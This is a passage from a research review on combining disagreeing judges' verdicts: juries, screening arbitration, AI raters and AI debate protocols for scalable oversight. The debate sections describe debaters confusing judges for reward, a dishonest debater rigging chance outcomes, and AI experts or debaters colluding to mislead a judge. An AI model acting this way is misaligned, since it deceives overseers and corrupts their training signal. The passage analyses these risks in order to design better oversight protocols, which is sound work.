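A hung-jury rate of 6% is low for panels of twelve. Twelve independent jurors would all agree in only 28% of cases if each were right 90% of the time, and in 1.4% if each were right 70% of the time. Jurors must therefore reach much of their agreement in the jury room. In a survey by Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, a quarter of jurors said that deliberation had changed their minds about the verdict. Waters and Hans found that other jurors go along with a verdict they would not have chosen.

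Smaller juries have not brought the expected fall in mistrials, according to *Jury Size and the Hung-Jury Paradox* (Luppi and Parisi, 2013). Smaller panels should in principle agree more often, and eleven American states have moved to juries of fewer than twelve in felony trials, partly in the hope of fewer mistrials. If discussion produces most of the agreement, the number of people who start out agreeing may matter less than simple arithmetic would imply.

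Hung juries seem to result mostly from the cases themselves, although popular accounts blame a stubborn juror with a personal agenda. The NIJ Journal's *Why Do Juries Hang?* lists the main reason researchers found for each of the 46 deadlocks. Weak evidence was the main reason in 27 cases, doubts about police witnesses in seven, jurors' concerns about fairness in another seven, and complexity in two. The researchers could not identify a reason in the other three. Poor discussion was never the main reason, though it contributed in more than a quarter of the cases. These classifications rest on the researchers' reading of a small number of trials, but the survey results are consistent with them. Juries that found the evidence evenly balanced were significantly more likely to hang, and jurors' race and other demographic characteristics did not predict deadlock.

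Individual holdouts were still common, with only one or two jurors standing against the rest in 42% of the hung juries. Compared with jurors who privately disagreed but gave in, these holdouts tended to find the police less believable and the defence case stronger. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues argue that abolishing unanimity would not fix the underlying problem, because it would produce more verdicts without improving the evidence.

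### Letting the majority overrule holdouts

Diamond and colleagues estimate that letting ten of twelve jurors decide would cut the hung-jury rate from 6.2% to about 3.6%. But their recordings of Arizona civil juries, which needed only six of eight votes, suggest that jurors can ignore a dissenter whose vote they don't need. On one jury, a man thought the plaintiff was entirely to blame for an accident, and the others had enough votes without him. The foreperson told him, "All right, no offense, but we are going to ignore you," and he took little further part in the discussion.

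Across the 16 juries that ended with dissenters, Diamond and colleagues found no holdout whose position rested on misremembered evidence or a misunderstanding of the law. In one case, the majority had misread the instructions. Most of its members thought a property owner was not liable for a dangerous condition if he had not believed it to be dangerous. The lone holdout correctly said that the owner's belief was irrelevant, but the jurors stopped discussing the instruction once a vote showed that the others had enough votes for a verdict.

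The trial judges recorded how they would have decided each case while the jurors were still deliberating. In the unanimous cases where the researchers could compare the two, the judge agreed with the jury about 80% of the time. Where there were holdouts, the judge sided with the jury's majority in eight cases and with the holdouts in six. Nobody knows who was right, and closer cases would produce more disagreement both among jurors and between judge and jury. But a six-to-two verdict was evidently much less secure than a unanimous one, and an institution that records only the outcome loses that information.

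In 1972, in *Johnson v. Louisiana*, the US Supreme Court allowed states to convict people of serious crimes without a unanimous jury. Justice White expected majorities to keep listening to reasoned objections even when they did not need the votes, while the dissenters feared that discussion would become a polite formality. The Arizona recordings contain examples of both. By the 2000s only Louisiana and Oregon still allowed such convictions, and in 2020 the Court ruled them unconstitutional in *Ramos v. Louisiana*, the case of a man convicted of murder by ten votes to two. The majority relied on the historical meaning of a jury trial and declined to weigh the costs and benefits of unanimity, so the ruling provides little evidence about which rule is more accurate. It does not apply to civil juries like those in Arizona, and in 2021 the Court held that prisoners cannot use it to challenge older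 convictions in federal court once their ordinary appeals are over.

Scotland has moved in the same direction without going as far. Its criminal juries have 15 members, and eight votes used to be enough to convict. The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* announced that in new trials from 1 January 2026, a conviction would require the votes of at least two-thirds of the jurors, or ten of a full jury. The Scottish Parliament had passed the reform by 71 votes to 46 (King, *From three verdicts to two*). The new majority was in force by June 2026, according to the WS Society's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2026).

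If 15 independent jurors were each right 70% of the time, the change would reduce wrongful convictions from 5% of innocent defendants to 0.4%, but raise wrongful acquittals from 5% of guilty defendants to 28%. Wrongful acquittals rise so much because a Scottish jury cannot abstain by failing to reach a verdict. If too few jurors vote to convict, the defendant is acquitted by default.

The same law abolished Scotland's third verdict, "not proven". This verdict was legally an acquittal with the same effect as "not guilty", rather than an abstention, although a jury could use it to signal doubt. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025), the new rules apply only if the indictment had not yet been read to the jury when the change took effect, so the old verdicts remained available in earlier trials. Days before the change,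 the society, which represents Scottish solicitors, still had significant concerns about removing the verdict.

### Withholding uncertain verdicts

A panel can also abstain because its judges are unsure, even if they agree. The developer asks for each judge's confidence and keeps only verdicts above a threshold. The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a wrong label does one unit of harm and a missing label does *d* units. A verdict that is right with probability *c* does 1 − c units of harm on average, so it is worth keeping only if

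c > 1 − d.

If a missing label does a quarter as much harm as a wrong one, the developer should keep verdicts that are more than 75% likely to be right.

Carro and colleagues applied such thresholds to people who had read an AI debate, some of whom later discussed it with others. Without a threshold, 61.3% of the verdicts were right. This rose to 74.0% among people who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after the debate, and to 75.0% among those who reported at least 85. The higher threshold kept only 27.6% of the verdicts.

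Confidence therefore predicted accuracy, but these judges were overconfident. People who reported confidence of 85 or more were right three times out of four, so a developer who needs labels that are 85% accurate cannot get them by setting the threshold at 85. The two groups also had only 219 people in total, so only about 60 verdicts passed the higher threshold, and the true accuracy of such verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 84%.

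About 56% of the discarded verdicts must have been right, slightly better than guessing, for the overall figure to be 61.3%. The formula for optimal weights gives a verdict with 56% accuracy about a fifth of the weight of one with 75% accuracy. Dropping such verdicts is simpler, and loses little information when labels are plentiful. When labels are scarce, the developer may do better to keep the uncertain verdicts at a low weight.

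Letting a panel abstain when it deadlocks does not help if discussion has led the panel to agree on a wrong answer. Carro and colleagues required panels of AI judges to reach a consensus. If those panels had abstained whenever they deadlocked, about 46% of their remaining verdicts would have been right, compared with 49% for the same panels' majorities before the discussion. Most of the loss in accuracy occurred in panels where two of the three judges had started from the true belief. Those panels' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Evidently, one mistaken judge with a veto could block a correct verdict and sometimes overturn it.

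### What abstention costs in training

Abstention improves the remaining labels by removing questions that judges find hard. Suppose 80% of the questions put to a medical chatbot are easy, and each doctor is right on 90% of them. The other 20% are hard, and each doctor is right on only 60%. If the developer keeps a verdict only when three independent doctors agree, 73% of the easy questions get a label, but only 28% of the hard ones do. Hard questions then make up less than 9% of the training data instead of 20%.

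The labels on hard questions are also much less accurate. When the three doctors agreed, they would be wrong on about 0.1% of easy questions and 23% of hard ones. Because most of the labeled questions are easy, the labels would be 97.9% accurate overall, and a developer who checked only that figure would not notice the problem.

Questions that mislead most doctors cause a different problem, because abstention does not remove them. If each doctor is right on only 30% of such questions, three doctors still agree on 37% of them, as often as doctors who are right 70% of the time agree. But 92.7% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong.

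A chatbot that gets no training signal on a question will still answer when asked, by extending what it learned from the labelled questions. Those are mostly questions whose answers the doctors found clear, so the chatbot may sound as sure about an unnamed blood-pressure tablet as it does about a common cold. If the protocol instead rejected answers by default when doctors disagreed, the chatbot would lose reward on every subject that divides them and might learn to avoid all those subjects.

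Real disagreements suggest that a filter keeping only unanimous verdicts would remove some subjects more than others. The HealthBench physicians disagreed about twice as often when the user had left out context or been unclear, so the filter would discard those cases about twice as often, even though a chatbot needs practice with such users. The psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a missing signal could do the most harm. Similarly, murder cases made up 13% of the trials in the four-court study but 24% of the hung juries.

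These figures show which questions a filter would remove, but not how much worse a model would behave if trained without them. A developer can at least report coverage for each subject to see what is missing, and lower the threshold for subjects that would otherwise drop out.

When judges disagree about values, a default rule settles the question in favor of one side, while giving no verdict leaves it open. Suppose again that 60% of doctors want the chatbot to send everyone like the man with the headache to a pharmacist, and 40% do not. A random panel of five would be unanimous less than 9% of the time, so if split panels gave no verdict, the chatbot would get almost no guidance on how cautious to be. If the developer instead rejected any answer that didn't send the person to a pharmacist unless all five doctors accepted it, such answers would pass only 1% of the time, even though 40% of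 doctors prefer them.

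## Sending split cases to more judges or a higher authority

When a panel gives no verdict, the chatbot has no guidance on the questions that divide its judges. Escalation puts more effort into those questions. If two doctors disagree about the ibuprofen advice, the developer can ask more doctors or let a kidney specialist decide. The developer can also look for a smaller question behind the dispute, such as whether the man's tablets interact with ibuprofen, and settle that instead.

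### Adding judges until one side leads

A developer who sends every answer to five doctors sometimes pays for opinions that cannot change the majority verdict, such as when the first three doctors agree. A sequential rule asks one doctor at a time and stops when one verdict leads by *m* votes. If the two possible verdicts are equally likely to be correct at the start and each doctor is independently right with probability *p*, the margin formula gives A, the accuracy of the final verdict.

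The average number of judges, N, depends on how fast the lead grows. Each judge moves it towards the right answer by 2p − 1 votes on average. At the end, the right answer is *m* votes ahead with probability A and *m* votes behind otherwise, so its average lead is m(2A − 1). Dividing the two gives

N = m(2A − 1) / (2p − 1).

If each doctor is right 70% of the time, adding doctors until one answer leads by two votes gives 84.5% accuracy and takes about 3.4 doctors on average. A fixed panel of five is right 83.7% of the time, and would take 3.9 doctors on average if it stopped as soon as three agreed. Waiting for a lead of three gives 92.7% accuracy with about 6.4 doctors on average, while a fixed panel needs eleven to reach 92.2%.

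The calculation is a version of gambler's ruin, the problem of a player who bets one coin at a time until winning or losing a set amount. *Strategic Queues with Priority Classes* (2025) gives the general formulas, which also cover unequal stopping points. Unequal stopping points are useful when one verdict is more likely from the start. If 90% of the chatbot's answers are safe, a single "safe" vote makes an answer 95.5% likely to be safe, but "unsafe" votes must outnumber "safe" votes by six to make it 94.7% likely to be unsafe.

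The rule is a special case of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The test divides the probability of the evidence so far under one hypothesis by its probability under another, and stops when the ratio passes an upper or lower limit. With judges who are right 70% of the time, a lead of three votes gives a ratio of 12.7. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average. If judges differ in accuracy, the test adds up their optimal weights instead of counting votes.

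Developers also need a limit on how many judges they will pay for. Li, Chen and colleagues (*Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing*, 2017) analysed human labelling with a price for each label and a maximum number per item. They showed that the lead required to stop should stay the same or shrink as the budget runs down, so a panel near its last judge can decide on weaker evidence. Their method also selects which worker to ask next.

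A fixed lead is less reliable on hard questions. If doctors are right only 55% of the time, one side leads by two after about four doctors, and that side is right 60% of the time. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) proposes a rule for when to stop asking more workers if their accuracy is unknown. Under the simplest form of the rule, halving the crowd's lean towards the right answer roughly quadruples the number of workers needed. *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (2013) reports a simulation, based on tasks from a commercial labelling platform, in which the error rate was below 5% with fewer than eight workers per task on average, far fewer than a fixed panel would have needed.

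Sequential voting can be extremely reliable when errors are close to independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it to have an AI model complete a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. For each move, the system drew answers from the model until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. If each answer is right 90% of the time, a lead of seven reduces the error rate to about one in 4.8 million. The system also discarded badly formatted answers because the researchers suspected these came with correlated errors.

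Human judges may be much less independent. Consider again the doctors who are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 30% of the time on the rest, where something misleads them. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but sequential voting does much worse than the formula predicts:

| Rule | Accuracy, independent errors | Average judges | Accuracy, some misleading questions | Average judges |
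|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel of five | 83.7% | 5 | 78.6% | 5 |
| Lead of two | 84.5% | 3.4 | 78.4% | 3.0 |
| Fixed panel of eleven | 92.2% | 11 | 80.6% | 11 |
| Lead of three | 92.7% | 6.4 | 80.2% | 5.2 |

Requiring a bigger lead barely helps, because adding doctors only confirms the wrong answer on misleading questions. The panel also stops sooner than the formula predicts, so a developer who tracked only the number of judges would think the process was going well.

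On questions of value, the rule picks a winner even though no answer is correct. If 60% of doctors want the chatbot to send everyone to a pharmacist, their side reaches a three-vote lead first in 77% of cases, and the minority does in the other 23%. Reaching that lead takes about eight doctors on average. A long dispute is only weak evidence that the question is one of value. After eleven doctors, 19% of such questions would still be undecided, compared with 10% of factual questions on which doctors are right 70% of the time.

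### Letting a higher authority decide

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on arbitration, in which further readers settle a disagreement between the first two. Many programmes have two people read every mammogram, and researchers can later check which women developed cancer. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women in Norway. Two radiologists independently scored each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either gave a score of 2 or more, the two discussed whether to recall the woman for further tests, and consulted a third radiologist if they could not agree.

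In about 7.4% of cases in the Norwegian programme, only one of the two radiologists scored the mammogram as abnormal. Three-quarters of these cases were dismissed after discussion. The rest led to recalls that revealed 697 cancers, or 23% of all those found by screening. In *Arbitration cancers*, Garnett (2011) found a much lower share at one English service, where arbitrated cases accounted for only 3.6% of cancers. One possible reason is that the Norwegian programme discussed even findings that a single radiologist considered "probably benign".

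Women whose cases the radiologists discussed and dismissed still had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer appearing before the next screening, compared with women whose mammograms both radiologists considered normal. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest more personalised follow-up. A developer could similarly keep a record of the original split after an arbiter approves an answer, since the approval does not make the answer as safe as one that nobody questioned.

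Arbitration removes many false alarms but also some correct warnings. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, asked 22 readers to arbitrate past cases from two London centres, and counted cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, which made up 3.9% of its 23,019 cases. Compared with recalling every woman whom either reader had flagged, arbitration there avoided recalling roughly 630 women without cancer, but dismissed 23 who had cancer or later developed it.

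Warren and colleagues also replaced the second reader with an AI system. Together, the human reader and the AI system flagged about a third of the cancers that doctors had originally found only between screenings or at the next one. Arbitration reduced that share to less than a tenth. In total, the arbiters overruled the AI system on 93 cancers it had flagged. Of the 84 cancers with a known location, the system had marked the wrong place for 36, so those warnings were right only by luck, but it had marked the cancer and nothing else for 24 others. An arbiter can therefore dismiss a correct warning, and the risk is probably greater when a person judges an AI system that draws on knowledge they lack.

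Adding a different kind of judge can also create more disagreements to settle. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the AI reader increased arbitrations by 142%. In another study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), an AI reader reduced initial human readings by 46.4% but increased arbitration readings by 60.3%. Total reading time still fell by about a third.

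Judges must reach their verdicts separately for arbitration to catch their disagreements. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined 1.1 million screenings in England. In some, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. When the first reader recommended a recall, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they couldn't see that decision and 33.0% of the time if they could. Differences between screening centres may explain part of the gap. But if a second reader simply follows the first, a case they would have disputed looks like an agreement and can bypass arbitration.

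A higher authority is most useful when it has relevant knowledge that the judges lack. A kidney specialist can say whether the man's tablets interact with ibuprofen, but has no special authority on how cautious a chatbot should be with strangers.

### Dividing cases by an AI rater's confidence

A developer can also let an AI rater decide most cases and send people only the cases where its confidence is low. AISI's research agenda points to 2024 work by Sophie Bridgers and colleagues on this approach, which they call hybridisation. The later full study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Raters had to decide whether each sentence was accurate.

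The AI rater searched the web and assessed each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the majority answer, and its confidence was the share of usable assessments that gave that answer. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the result may be slightly overstated, although a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI rater alone.

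Jain and colleagues then gave human raters different kinds of AI help. Search results and quoted evidence worked best, raising the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some raters who received this help had taken part in earlier experiments, so practice may explain part of the gain. By a later round, unassisted raters had improved so much that the evidence no longer helped. Showing raters the AI rater's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

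The study shows that people can improve on an AI rater that outperforms them overall, if they work on the right cases. Developers will need to recheck which cases those are as AI raters improve. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies a similar principle to a newer AI judge, accepting its verdicts when its confidence is high and escalating the rest.

Under this approach, people never review the AI rater's confident mistakes. The reported figures imply that the rater made about 125 mistakes on sentences above the threshold, around three-quarters of the mistakes that remained in the most accurate version of the system.

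### Narrowing the dispute

Judges may be able to settle a smaller question even when the original is too hard for them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this idea in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, where a weaker AI model judges disagreements between AI experts. Their protocol draws on human mediation, in which a third party helps people find the crux, the point their dispute depends on.

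Two AI experts answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, which might be a premise, a step in the reasoning or a smaller question. Each expert updates its confidence, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reads the whole exchange before choosing an answer. In the comparison debates, the experts had to defend their original answers throughout.

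Jiang and colleagues used 620 multiple-choice questions from three collections of very difficult academic problems. They kept only questions on which exactly one of the two experts was right at first. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both small models that are now old. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, averaged across the collections and judges:

| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
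|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Judge reads separate arguments | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better expert's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, and in 11 of 12 when the researchers balanced the questions so that each expert was initially right about half the time. But it was less accurate overall than taking the first answer of the better expert in each pair. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it also did worse than letting the judge read the experts' separate arguments.

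The judges had little to do with the result. Jiang and colleagues express the judge's accuracy roughly as

P(experts agree on the right answer) + P(experts still disagree) × q,

where *q* is the judge's chance of choosing correctly when the experts still disagree. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases. When they did, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer 605 times out of 607, and it had to settle only 12 remaining disputes. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether AI experts can correct each other, and hardly tested whether a weak judge can check a narrower point.

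Jiang and colleagues warn of "agreement traps", in which both experts settle on a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the other expert's answer in 86% of its turns, often abandoning a correct one. The method also depends on the experts being honest, since two AI systems that wanted to mislead the judge could agree on a false answer. With more capable judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution, possibly because such judges learn more from the conflict between experts.

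A panel of human judges could use a similar procedure when its members disagree, though the study did not involve such disagreements. Two doctors might trace their dispute about ibuprofen to one drug interaction and look it up, or realise that they have assumed different ages for the man and have the chatbot ask. If they agree on all the facts and still disagree about the advice, they know the dispute is about how cautious to be.

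### Checking verdicts that nobody disputes

The main weakness of escalating only split cases is that unanimous mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose two doctors are independently right 70% of the time and an infallible specialist settles their disagreements. The specialist sees 42% of cases, but the system is still wrong on the 9% where both doctors make the same mistake. If the doctors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the specialist sees only 29% of cases and the system is wrong on 15%. Escalation then looks more efficient because there are fewer disputes, even though more mistakes get through.

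In the Norwegian study, 911 cancers appeared between screenings, and in 735 of these cases two radiologists had both read the earlier mammogram as normal. Most of these readings were probably not mistakes, since some tumours are invisible at screening or grow afterwards. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which experts who knew about a later cancer could see it on 20–25% of earlier mammograms. If the same share applied here, both radiologists missed a visible cancer in roughly 150 to 180 cases.

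Larger panels make fewer unanimous mistakes but escalate more cases. Kohli's nine AI judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 29 of those. The majority was wrong on 280 questions in total, so escalating all 681 split questions to a perfect authority would have caught about 90% of the errors.

The developer can estimate how often unanimous verdicts are wrong by having a specialist or a more careful panel audit a random sample of them. If the auditors find 18 mistakes in 200 cases, the estimated error rate is 9%, and the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%. If they find none in 300, the true rate is probably below 1%. Mixing in split cases and hiding the original verdicts makes it harder for auditors to follow the panel.

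Auditors also make mistakes, which can matter a great deal when real errors are rare. Suppose 1% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, and auditors catch 80% of those but also reject 5% of correct verdicts. They will report an error rate of about 5.8%. If *d* is the share of real errors that auditors catch and *f* is the share of correct verdicts that they wrongly reject, a better estimate of the true error rate is

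(reported rate − f) / (d − f),

which here gives (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%. The developer can estimate *d* and *f* by including cases with known answers. With rates this low, even a small mistake in *f* would throw off the estimate, so an audit needs either very accurate auditors or many test cases.

Two recent studies of AI judges show how hard it can be to establish who is right. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a person reviewed cases that two AI judges had apparently both got wrong, because the answer key could have been wrong instead. The person also reviewed control cases. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three AI judges unanimously passed 45 proofs that a human grader had failed. A stronger AI model re-graded 25 of these without seeing the earlier verdicts, and agreed with the human on 15 and with the judges on 10. The stronger model may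 share blind spots with the judges, so this result does not show how many of the passes were mistakes.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify errors that AI judges share. In up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system appeared significantly better only when the analysis ignored shared errors. Reusing trusted examples takes fewer resources than running new audits, but the examples may not resemble the cases that arise in practice.

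Random audits are inefficient at finding rare mistakes. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI system to choose which mammograms to check again. Of 10,889 women screened in Scotland, the system flagged 1,345 whom the usual two readers had not recalled. Human readers reviewed these cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Four of those 11 cases had already been through arbitration. A targeted check like this finds mistakes but cannot measure how many remain among the cases it does not select. A developer could check most of the suspicious cases and a small random sample of the rest.

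AISI notes that people who audit AI systems may struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. Adding known mistakes to the cases they review could help, and would also show how many the auditors miss. Auditors also need to differ from the original judges in relevant ways. If every doctor on the panel learned the same outdated guideline about ibuprofen, auditors who learned it too will confirm the panel's mistakes.

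## Split verdicts in AI debate

The original debate proposal describes one judge and adds others mainly to correct that judge's errors. Irving and colleagues worried that people believe whatever fits their existing opinions, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood might win regardless of what the other side says. They suggested taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, giving better judges more weight, and identifying questions people cannot judge confidently. One way to find better judges is to compare their verdicts with the majority's, but, as with NUTMEG, this could penalise a lone judge who is right.

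In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell expected people and cultures to keep disagreeing about which actions are good even if they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. They also suspected that debate amplifies a judge's existing ability, helping judges above some threshold and misleading those below it. If so, a single debate could help some members of a panel and mislead others.

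*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a mathematical treatment of debate, suggests treating the judge as one of the settings that define the game, rather than as a player in it. Changing the judge therefore changes the game, and perhaps which arguments win. Debaters who face five doctors with different outlooks are playing five games at once, with the same arguments in each, and the reward rule determines how much each game counts.

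### Three reward rules for one panel

Suppose five doctors judge a debate about the ibuprofen advice, and the debater arguing for "safe" has one statement left. It could stress that the man will take the tablets for only a few days, point out how many people with high blood pressure take ibuprofen without trouble, or cite trial data. Each doctor then states how likely the advice is to be safe and votes for the more likely answer. The table gives the debater's reward under three rules. The opponent receives 1 minus that reward.

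| Closing statement | Doctors' stated chance of "safe" | Majority | Vote share | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short course | 55%, 55%, 55%, 10%, 10% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| Common practice | 55%, 55%, 55%, 55%, 5% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Trial data | 90%, 90%, 45%, 45%, 45% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.63 |

Under majority rule, the debater gets the same reward for a 3–2 win as for a 4–1 win, so it has no reason to cite common practice rather than the short course. If the reward depends on vote share, the debater gains by persuading the fourth doctor. If the reward is the doctors' average confidence, the debater should cite the trial data, even though doing so loses the vote, because it leaves two doctors nearly sure that the advice is safe and the other three close to undecided.

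Average confidence preserves the most information, since it distinguishes a panel that barely leans one way from a panel that is sure. But it also rewards a debater for making a few judges very confident. A score based on the logarithm of the odds would reward this even more, because one doctor at 99.9% would add as much to the total as 34 doctors at 55%.

Assigning one randomly chosen judge to each debate is already close to rewarding vote share, because a debater that does not know who will judge wins with a probability equal to the share of the pool it would persuade. Irving and colleagues similarly observe that noisy win-or-lose verdicts can act as smooth scores. Switching from single judges to majority panels therefore makes each verdict less noisy and also changes what the debaters aim for.

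The choice of rule also affects how debaters behave when they are losing. Irving and colleagues compare them to Go players, who start risky fights when they are behind because only winning matters, not the final score. Suppose a debater is sure to lose 3–2 unless it makes a reckless claim, which would give it a 30% chance of winning 3–2 but otherwise turn all five doctors against it. The claim would raise its expected reward from 0 to 0.3 under majority rule, but lower it from 0.4 to 0.18 under a vote-share rule. Irving and colleagues proposed a graded score between −1 and 1 for this reason, though it requires more of the judge.

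Scoring debaters by vote share or by judges' average confidence does not protect a minority on questions of value. If 60% of doctors prefer advice that sends a patient to a pharmacist, a vote-share rule still pushes debaters towards that advice, though less strongly than a majority vote does. The minority gains only if a debater finds an answer that more doctors can accept.

These are predictions from the arithmetic of the rewards. Carro and colleagues compared methods of combining verdicts on finished debates but did not train debaters using any of those methods.

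### When a judge answers "I don't know"

A doctor judging a debate may do better to admit that they can't tell which debater is right than to guess. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* allows ties and predicts that they will be common between strong debaters, because a debater who contradicts a true statement should lose. If judges can answer "I don't know", the developer has to decide how to score that answer.

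Suppose the debater for "safe" is losing 4–1 under a vote-share rule, which gives it a reward of 0.2. It makes a confusing technical claim, and two of the four doctors who opposed it switch to "I don't know", leaving one in favor, two against and two undecided. If the debaters split the undecided votes equally, its reward rises to 0.4. If the developer cancels those votes, its reward rises to 0.33. A losing debater therefore gains from confusion under both rules, and gains more when the debaters split the votes.

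The developer could instead give neither debater credit for an undecided vote and still divide by five. The losing debater then stays at 0.2 and gains nothing by confusing doctors, although its opponent falls from 0.8 to 0.4. But the game is no longer zero-sum, because the debaters' combined score rises when doctors pick a side. Both debaters therefore share an interest in talking doctors out of justified doubts. Irving and colleagues rejected another non-zero-sum rule, a bonus for both sides when both seem honest, because debaters might collude to get it.

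If judges give probabilities, the protocol needs no separate rule for undecided judges. In the debates reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges could express low confidence when a debate was confusing or impossible to decide. The paper argues that debate can remain useful without settling every question, provided that debaters cannot mislead judges into being confidently wrong. However, if debaters are rewarded according to the judges' average confidence, a judge who states 50% gives each debater half a point, so a debater who would otherwise lose still gains by confusing that judge.

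Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if the debater also shows that the ignorance is justified. In their example, two debaters argue about who would win a long game, but have only 100 moves to demonstrate their answer. One debater says that 100 moves are too few to tell. The two then play, with that debater trying to delay and the other trying to win quickly. If the game ends within 100 moves, the claim of ignorance was wrong.

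In the ibuprofen debate, one side could argue that nobody can judge the advice without knowing which tablets the man takes. The other side could win by showing that the advice holds for all the common ones. Debaters gain less from confusion when their opponents get a chance to clear it up. But it is hard to check whether debaters plead ignorance as often as they should. Developers would notice if debaters did so often enough to make debate useless, but they might not notice a debater who should have admitted ignorance and was never caught.

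"I don't know" is also a poor answer to some splits, because a doctor may know all the relevant facts and know that colleagues want more caution. Irving and Askell wanted trained models to express disagreement where people have no reliable common answer. A debater could do that by saying that about 60% of doctors would accept the advice, a factual claim the developer can test by asking doctors.

### Human answers as random draws

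The debate protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats each human answer as a random draw. If 60% of raters would say "yes" to a question, asking one at random returns "yes" with probability 0.6.

Later work addressed a problem that the original debate proposal had left open. When a task involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose the chance outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the overall result is extremely unlikely. Suppose a task includes ten questions on which doctors split evenly. If the debater may report one doctor's answer to each, it could report "yes" every time, although ten independent random draws would all be "yes" with a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

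Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks an AI system to review studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan tells the system to find studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Whether a study is clearly flawed is a matter of human judgement. Debater A claims that the plan, carried out properly, ends in "yes" at least two-thirds of the time, and debater B disputes this. They go through the plan step by step:

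1. Debater A states the probability that the next answer is "yes". It might say that 75% of raters would call a certain study flawed.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two and keeps only the part after the decimal point. If either debater chose at random, neither can control the result.
3. If the result is no higher than A's stated probability, the debate continues as if the answer had been "yes". Otherwise it continues with "no".
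4. Debater B may stop the debate and challenge A's stated probability. The verifier, the procedure that decides the winner, then collects many human answers to that one question. A wins if the share of "yes" answers is close enough to 75%, and B wins if it is not.
5. If B never challenges, the plan's final answer decides the debate, and A wins if it is "yes".

Here the debaters must accurately describe how human judges would split. A debater who claims that 95% of raters would call the study flawed, when only 75% would, loses if the other side challenges the claim. The verifier needs human answers to only one question per debate, however long the plan is. If A's overall claim is true, A can win at least 60% of the time against any opponent. If the plan would end in "yes" less than a third of the time, B can keep A from winning more than 40% of the time. Repeating the debate about 65 times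 and taking the majority outcome would raise A's minimum chance of winning with a true claim from 60% to about 95%.

### How many answers the verifier needs

Small errors in the stated probabilities can add up over a long plan. The proof therefore requires a K-Lipschitz condition, which limits how sensitive the plan's outcome is to human answers. If the probability of "yes" shifts by at most δ on every question, the probability that the plan ends in "yes" can shift by at most about Kδ.

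A plan that picks one of a thousand questions at random and returns the answer has K = 1, because its outcome is an average over the questions. A plan that needs ten "yes" answers in a row is more sensitive. If each answer is "yes" 99% of the time, the plan succeeds 90.4% of the time. If that probability drops to 98% for each answer, the success rate drops to 81.7%, so an error of one point per question changes the result by almost nine points. No plan can have a K much larger than its number of steps, but a long plan can have a small K.

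When B challenges, the verifier collects

r = 192d² log 100 answers, where d = ⌈150K⌉,

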